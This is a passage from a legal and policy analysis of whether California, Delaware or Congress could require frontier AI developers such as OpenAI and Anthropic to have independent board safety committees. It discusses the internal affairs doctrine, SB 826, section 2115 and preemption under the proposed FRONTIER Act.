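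Congress could attribute a joint venture's training to each large owner that receives the model. It could define a large owner using the control test in the Bank Holding Company Act, which treats a company as controlling a bank if it holds at least 25 per cent of any class of voting shares or can choose a majority of the directors. Each owner in the example would then have 1.3 × 10^26 operations attributed to it and would need a committee.

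But a 25 per cent threshold that counted all shares could be too broad, because it would attribute OpenAI's training to Microsoft. Some legislators might welcome that, since Microsoft profits from the models, though it would be odd to make Microsoft's directors oversee training that another company's board controls. The law could attribute training only to owners that can direct or block it, as the two partners in the example can. Owners could try to avoid that by dividing the venture into eight equal stakes, so a regulator should also be able to consider who paid for the training and who received the model.

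### Letting the group choose

The NAIC's model rule for insurance regulation lets a company that controls a group of insurers choose to have its own audit committee serve for all of them. The rule's definition of an audit committee includes an "equivalent body". Federal banking law similarly lets a holding company's audit committee serve for a subsidiary bank, with stricter conditions for the largest banks.

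An AI statute could combine this choice with a default. The ultimate parent's board would have to form the committee unless the group notified the regulator in advance that it had chosen another body. That body would need independent members, access to the laboratory's staff and documents, and a binding right to stop training and release. OpenAI could keep its committee at the nonprofit, and Alphabet could create one at Google DeepMind if it gave the members enough authority. In a group without a corporate board, the owners would have to set up an equivalent body in their partnership or LLC agreement and give its members duties that couldn't be waived.

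A group might use the choice to pick the most compliant directors, or those furthest from the models. The regulator could refuse a body that failed the conditions, and the parent should remain liable if the committee stopped working or the group moved training beyond the committee's authority. A single rule would be simpler to enforce, but it risks forcing OpenAI or Anthropic, or both, to rebuild an arrangement that may already be adequate, because OpenAI's committee is at its parent and Anthropic's is at the company itself.

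### Records that would settle the choice

The best way to choose between the rules would be to trace several recent decisions at each developer, including decisions to start a training run, continue tests after an incident and release a model. For each decision, investigators would record the highest body that received the safety evidence beforehand and whether that body could have blocked the decision. If parent boards regularly saw the evidence, binding the parent would be enough. If the evidence usually reached only the laboratory's managers, the statute would need to put a committee closer to them or give the parent's committee strong rights to information.

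At OpenAI, the most useful documents would be the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, the nonprofit board's September 2024 resolution on the committee's powers, and the records of the two formal delays. The minutes from May to July 2026 would show what the committee knew before the attack on Hugging Face. California's lawsuit may make some of these documents public. The memorandum requires the public benefit corporation to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked the corporation to describe the committee's work in those reports and to confirm that the committee's powers would survive a public offering.

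Anthropic could publish its safety committee's charter and say whether the committee has ever stopped or delayed a model. Alphabet and SpaceX could publish their internal rules on who may approve a large training run. Congress could require such disclosures from all four companies before deciding which board to bind.

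## Whether a state or only Congress can impose a board committee

A state can't necessarily dictate how a company headquartered there organises its board. Courts usually leave that to the state of incorporation, under a rule called the internal affairs doctrine. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so a California law requiring them to have safety committees would face an objection that doesn't apply to the state's disclosure rules for frontier AI. Delaware could pass the same law without that problem, and Congress could override the doctrine.

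### One company, one state's rules

The internal affairs doctrine covers relations among a corporation and its directors, officers and shareholders, but not the corporation's dealings with outsiders, such as its contracts or the injuries it causes. California can regulate the wages a Delaware corporation pays in San Francisco, but Delaware law normally determines how that corporation's shareholders elect directors.

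Courts first stated the doctrine in the 1860s, when most companies did business only in the state that had chartered them, according to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review. The doctrine survived the growth of national companies partly because a single set of rules is easy to follow.

The U.S. Supreme Court has discussed the doctrine at length in only two cases, both about takeovers. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), it struck down an Illinois law that could cover companies incorporated elsewhere if Illinois residents owned at least 10 per cent of the shares. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), it upheld an Indiana law that applied only to Indiana corporations and denied votes to anyone who bought a controlling block of shares unless the other shareholders agreed. The Court reasoned that if every state regulated voting only in the corporations it had created,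 each corporation would be subject to only one state's law.

Neither case decided whether the Constitution requires the doctrine or whether it is only a custom courts follow when two states' laws conflict. California's legislature can tell the state's courts to make an exception if the doctrine is a custom, but not if the Constitution requires it.

### California's section 2115

California has tried since the 1970s to govern some companies incorporated elsewhere through section 2115 of its Corporations Code. The section applies if a company does more than half its business in California, measured by property, payroll and sales, and people with California addresses hold more than half its voting shares. The company must then follow California's rules on matters such as removing directors and voting on mergers.

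The section exempts companies listed on the main stock exchanges, so it mostly concerns private ones. It wouldn't require OpenAI to have a safety committee, because none of the rules it lists concern committees. OpenAI might also fail the shareholding test, since Microsoft, which has a large stake, is in Washington state and other large investors are abroad.

The best-known challenge to section 2115 is *VantagePoint Venture v. Examen, Inc.*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2005. Examen, a Delaware corporation, had agreed to a merger. The venture capital firm VantagePoint owned 83 per cent of Examen's preferred shares and none of its common shares. Under Delaware law all the shareholders voted together, which gave VantagePoint 13.5 per cent of the votes. Under California law the preferred shareholders would have voted separately, and VantagePoint could have blocked the merger.

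The court applied Delaware law. It objected that a company might meet California's tests one year and fail them the next, so its shareholders could never be sure what rights they had. It also held that the Constitution requires courts to apply the law of the state of incorporation except in the rarest situations, such as when that law is inconsistent with national policy on interstate or foreign commerce.

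Courts elsewhere don't have to accept that view of the Constitution, and *Dormancy and Delaware* points out that the U.S. Supreme Court has never adopted it. In 1982 a California appeals court applied section 2115 to a Utah corporation, although another panel questioned that decision in 2003. Kirkland & Ellis's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2005) advised investors that the Delaware ruling had not completely settled the matter for private companies. A commentator on JD Supra doubts that California's courts will follow the ruling.

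Examen sued in Delaware five days before VantagePoint sued in California, and the California court waited for the Delaware courts to decide. A developer fighting a California regulator couldn't easily copy that tactic, because a private party can't sue a state in another state's courts unless the state being sued consents. The dispute would probably go to a California or federal court.

California would also have a better argument for a safety committee than VantagePoint had for its separate vote. Examen couldn't obey both states, because one required a single vote and the other required two. A developer could add a committee without breaking Delaware law, which already lets boards form them. The argument weakens if the committee can stop a release that the rest of the board wants, because California would then be taking from those directors a decision that Delaware law gives them.

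### SB 826 and the boards of California companies

In 2018 California went further and required certain companies to have women on their boards. Proskauer's *California Women on Boards Law Ruled Unconstitutional But California Will Appeal* (2022) explains that the law, SB 826, applied to publicly held corporations headquartered in California, even if they were incorporated elsewhere. Each needed at least one woman on its board by the end of 2019, and boards of six or more needed three by the end of 2021. The fine was $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for later ones, but the state had not fined anyone by May 2022.

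A safety committee law with the same coverage would have bound Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic in December 2026. It would not have covered OpenAI, which is in California but not listed, or SpaceX, which is listed but has its headquarters in Texas.

Opponents challenged SB 826 in two main cases. In Crest v. Padilla, three taxpayers sued in state court in 2019 to stop California from spending public money enforcing it. After a trial without a jury, a Los Angeles judge ruled on 13 May 2022 that the law violated the equal protection clause of the state constitution. Milstead (2022), in *California Trial Court Strikes Down Women on Boards Law*, notes that the decision blocked the whole law, including a requirement to report board membership, which the judge had not specifically addressed. Cooley (2022) reported that the state would appeal.

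In Meland v. Weber, a shareholder of the security equipment maker OSI Systems argued in federal court that SB 826 pushed him to discriminate by sex when he voted for directors. A district judge dismissed the case because the law regulated companies, not shareholders. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the dismissal in 2021, according to Midpage's *Creighton Meland v. Shirley Weber*. The ruling concerned only whether he could sue. It would help a shareholder challenge a safety committee law only if that law also affected how shareholders voted.

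California had passed a similar law in 2020, AB 979, which required boards to include directors from under-represented communities. A federal court struck it down too. Perkins Coie's *California's "Underrepresented Communities" Board Diversity Law Struck Down in Federal Court* reported that state court rulings against both laws were then on appeal.

Courts struck down SB 826 and AB 979 for classifying directors by sex, race or similar characteristics. A rule that committee members must have no financial ties to the company doesn't do that. The decisions are sometimes treated as proof that California can't regulate the boards of Delaware companies, but they didn't rest on that ground. Troutman Pepper (2021) called the internal affairs doctrine a "not-yet-invoked" defence for companies incorporated elsewhere. The doctrine would be the natural objection to a safety committee law, and the decisions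 give little guidance on whether it would succeed.

### Signs that the doctrine is weakening

New York's highest court adopted a looser version of the doctrine in Eccles v. Shamrock Capital Advisors (2024). The founders and other shareholders of FanDuel, a betting company headquartered in New York but incorporated in Scotland, said the directors had undervalued their shares in a merger. The court presumed that Scots law applied, but said New York law could displace it if New York had a dominant interest and Scotland had a minimal one. Only 10 to 15 per cent of FanDuel's revenue came from New York customers, and the company had offices and shareholders in Scotland, so the court applied Scots law.

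The same court confirmed in 2025 that it would not readily displace the doctrine. DLA Piper (2025) describes Ezrasons v. Rudd, in which a shareholder of the British bank Barclays relied on two New York statutes to sue its directors. The court held that those statutes didn't replace English law. A legislature that wants to regulate out-of-state boards should therefore say so expressly.

A 2023 U.S. Supreme Court ruling may give states another way to impose a board committee. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, the Court upheld a California law that forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever the pigs were raised. The justices rejected the argument that a state law is invalid just because it has large effects elsewhere. *Dormancy and Delaware* argues that the ruling could leave the internal affairs doctrine less protected.

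California could copy the pork law by forbidding any company to sell a frontier model in the state unless its board had an independent safety committee. But the pork law concerns how farmers make a product, and this law would concern who governs the manufacturer, so a court might see it as a regulation of boards rather than of sales. The sales ban also wouldn't cover a laboratory that sells nothing.

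Sterk argues in *Internal Affairs Revisited* that courts should treat the internal affairs doctrine as a flexible standard. That would help California, which could show that most of a developer's staff work there and most of its decisions are made there. It would also create uncertainty, because several states could claim authority over the board of a company that operates in every state.

### Rules on conduct and rules on composition

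The disclosure and audit duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws are owed to the public or the government, so the internal affairs doctrine hardly applies to them. None of the three laws sets the membership of a board committee.

The doctrine is a likely reason, but politics probably mattered too. California's governor vetoed a much more demanding AI safety bill in 2024, and the next year legislators passed a law centered on transparency, because disclosure was easier to pass and to defend in court.

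Supporters of a state mandate can reply that a safety committee is also meant to prevent a model from hurting people who have no connection to the company, and that protecting them is normally a matter for the state where they live. But the law would do this by changing who sits on the board and what they can decide. Manesh (2020) uses SB 826 to illustrate the "inescapable indeterminacy" at the doctrine's edges.

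A state could get some of the benefit with less legal risk. It could require each developer to disclose whether it has an independent safety committee and, if not, why. It could require the outside auditor to send its report to every director. Or it could require an independent safety panel outside the board, as California's charity law allows for audit committees. That panel would be harder to challenge, but the directors could ignore it unless the law also gave it power over releases.

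States already require insurers to have board committees as a condition of their licences, and many of those insurers are incorporated in other states. Insurance is a special case because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves most of its regulation to the states and removes the usual commerce clause objection, and Congress has passed no such law for AI.

### What Delaware and Texas could do

Delaware could require a safety committee at every Delaware corporation that trains frontier models. Under the reasoning in CTS, this would be an ordinary use of the state's power over its own corporations. One statute would cover OpenAI's public benefit corporation, the nonprofit that controls it, and Anthropic. Delaware's attorney general has already secured a safety committee at OpenAI by agreement, but that agreement rests on the state's power over charities, so it can't be extended to Anthropic.

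The statute would not cover SpaceX. Musk moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down his Tesla pay package. Texas would have to pass its own law, and it is unlikely to be the first state to do so because it has been courting companies that dislike Delaware's courts.

Delaware has strong financial reasons to hesitate too. *Dormancy and Delaware* reports that incorporation provided over 28 per cent of the state's net revenue by 2022. New Jersey was the leading state for incorporation until it passed stricter laws in 1913, and companies then turned to Delaware. A rule for a handful of AI developers wouldn't cost Delaware much revenue directly, but other companies might worry that they would be next.

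A developer that disliked the rule could reincorporate elsewhere without moving its offices or staff. To do so, a Delaware corporation needs approval from its board and, generally, from holders of a majority of its voting shares. Anthropic's founders could win the shareholder vote, but the directors its trust elects could block a move. OpenAI would need its nonprofit's support, and the attorneys general would probably object to a move that weakened its safety commitments.

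Leaving Delaware doesn't cancel obligations a company incurred before it left. Mondaq's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* describes three shareholder lawsuits filed before Tesla moved to Texas. The Delaware court dismissed them because a Tesla bylaw required such cases to go to Texas courts. It explained that Delaware's conversion statute preserves the law that applies to earlier events, but not where lawsuits over them must be heard. A developer that ignored a safety committee rule while incorporated in Delaware could therefore still be liable after leaving, but it would have no duty to keep a committee from then on.

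*Dormancy and Delaware* finds no substantial evidence of a general exodus, and two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies remain Delaware corporations. These facts are reassuring for Delaware's budget, but they provide little evidence about a mandate aimed at about ten companies, because a single departure would matter.

### Congress and federal agencies

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and valid federal law overrides state law. Frontier developers buy chips, rent data centres and sell access to models across state lines. Even a laboratory with no customers takes part in that commerce when it buys computing equipment. Congress could therefore require the committee directly, and a company could no longer avoid the requirement by reincorporating elsewhere. Congress has already required audit committees at listed companies and large banks.

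A federal agency can't assume it has the same power. In Business Roundtable v. SEC (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an SEC rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting power of their existing shareholders. The SEC relied on its broad authority over exchange rules, but the court held that this authority didn't let it regulate how companies divide power among their shareholders. Otherwise the SEC could have written a federal corporate law by controlling access to the stock market.

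Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley avoided that problem because Congress expressly ordered the SEC to act and specified what the committee had to be. An AI statute should do the same. If the Commerce Department tried to require committees through its rules on safety frameworks under the FRONTIER Act, it would face much the same challenge the SEC did. It might have a harder time, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

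### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could also block state committee mandates without passing one itself. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an order that December directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them.

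The order couldn't repeal SB 53 or any other state law. The task force has to persuade a court that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and the pork ruling makes the constitutional argument harder. The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage a legislature, and a board committee law would be an attractive target because it is also open to the internal affairs objection. The White House has also opposed state bills directly, as it did in Utah.

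The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override state law only on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the provision is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The provision doesn't cover board composition, so a state might lose its disclosure law but keep the power to attempt a committee mandate, which is more legally doubtful than a disclosure law.

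Developers could argue that a committee falls under the second subject. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers any assessment of a developer's risk practices by "a person other than its developer", and an independent director is arguably such a person. The better reading is that directors acting as a company's board are part of the company. But the same provision clearly covers state approvals that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model, if they relate to catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not make a safety committee a condition of a licence, even though it does this for insurers.

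The bill would not preempt general state laws that don't target AI developers. Delaware could therefore require a risk committee at every very large corporation, though it has even less reason to do that than to single out AI developers. The final wording of Trahan's revised bill could change this.

### Mistral, DeepSeek and other foreign developers

The internal affairs doctrine also favours a foreign company's home law, as the FanDuel and Barclays cases show. Congress can override the doctrine for a foreign company that does business in the United States. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer includes any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model above the compute threshold, so it could cover Mistral and DeepSeek if they trained one.

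An American law can include a foreign company in its definition more easily than it can change the company's board. Mistral is a French simplified joint-stock company, a form that doesn't need a board. The law would have to accept an equivalent body, as the SEC's audit committee rule does for some foreign structures. An American court could fine DeepSeek, but it would have trouble collecting from a Chinese company with few assets in the United States, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to help.

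Congress would have more influence through market access. It could forbid American cloud companies and app stores from offering models from a developer without a qualifying committee. The 2024 TikTok law similarly restricted companies that distributed or hosted the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A 2020 law also threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if their auditors refused inspection, and in 2022 China gave American inspectors full access for the first time. But those companies wanted to keep their American listings. The same pressure might work on Mistral, which sells to businesses, but much less on a developer that gives its models away.

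Even under a complete ban on DeepSeek, people could keep running copies of any weights it had already published. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind anyone who knowingly "acts in concert" with the developer, but an American firm that had downloaded the weights on its own could argue that it wasn't acting with DeepSeek. Congress could regulate that firm directly if the firm offered the model to others, but it couldn't practically regulate every private user.

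### The ruling or statute that would settle it

The clearest test would be a California law requiring an independent safety committee at a company like Anthropic, which is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. The law would have to avoid classifying people by sex or race, so that a court couldn't decide the case on the grounds used against SB 826. The U.S. Supreme Court would then have to decide whether the Constitution protects the internal affairs doctrine or whether one state may add to another state's board rules. A ruling by Delaware's courts alone wouldn't settle the question, and the case could take years.

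Congress could settle the question sooner by statute. It could require the committee regardless of the law of the state of incorporation, and specify whether states may add stricter requirements. If it didn't want a national mandate, it could authorise states to regulate the boards of developers that operate within their borders, much as it left insurance regulation to them in 1945. That would remove the commerce clause objection, but developers could face different committee rules in different states unless Congress also decided which state's rule took priority.
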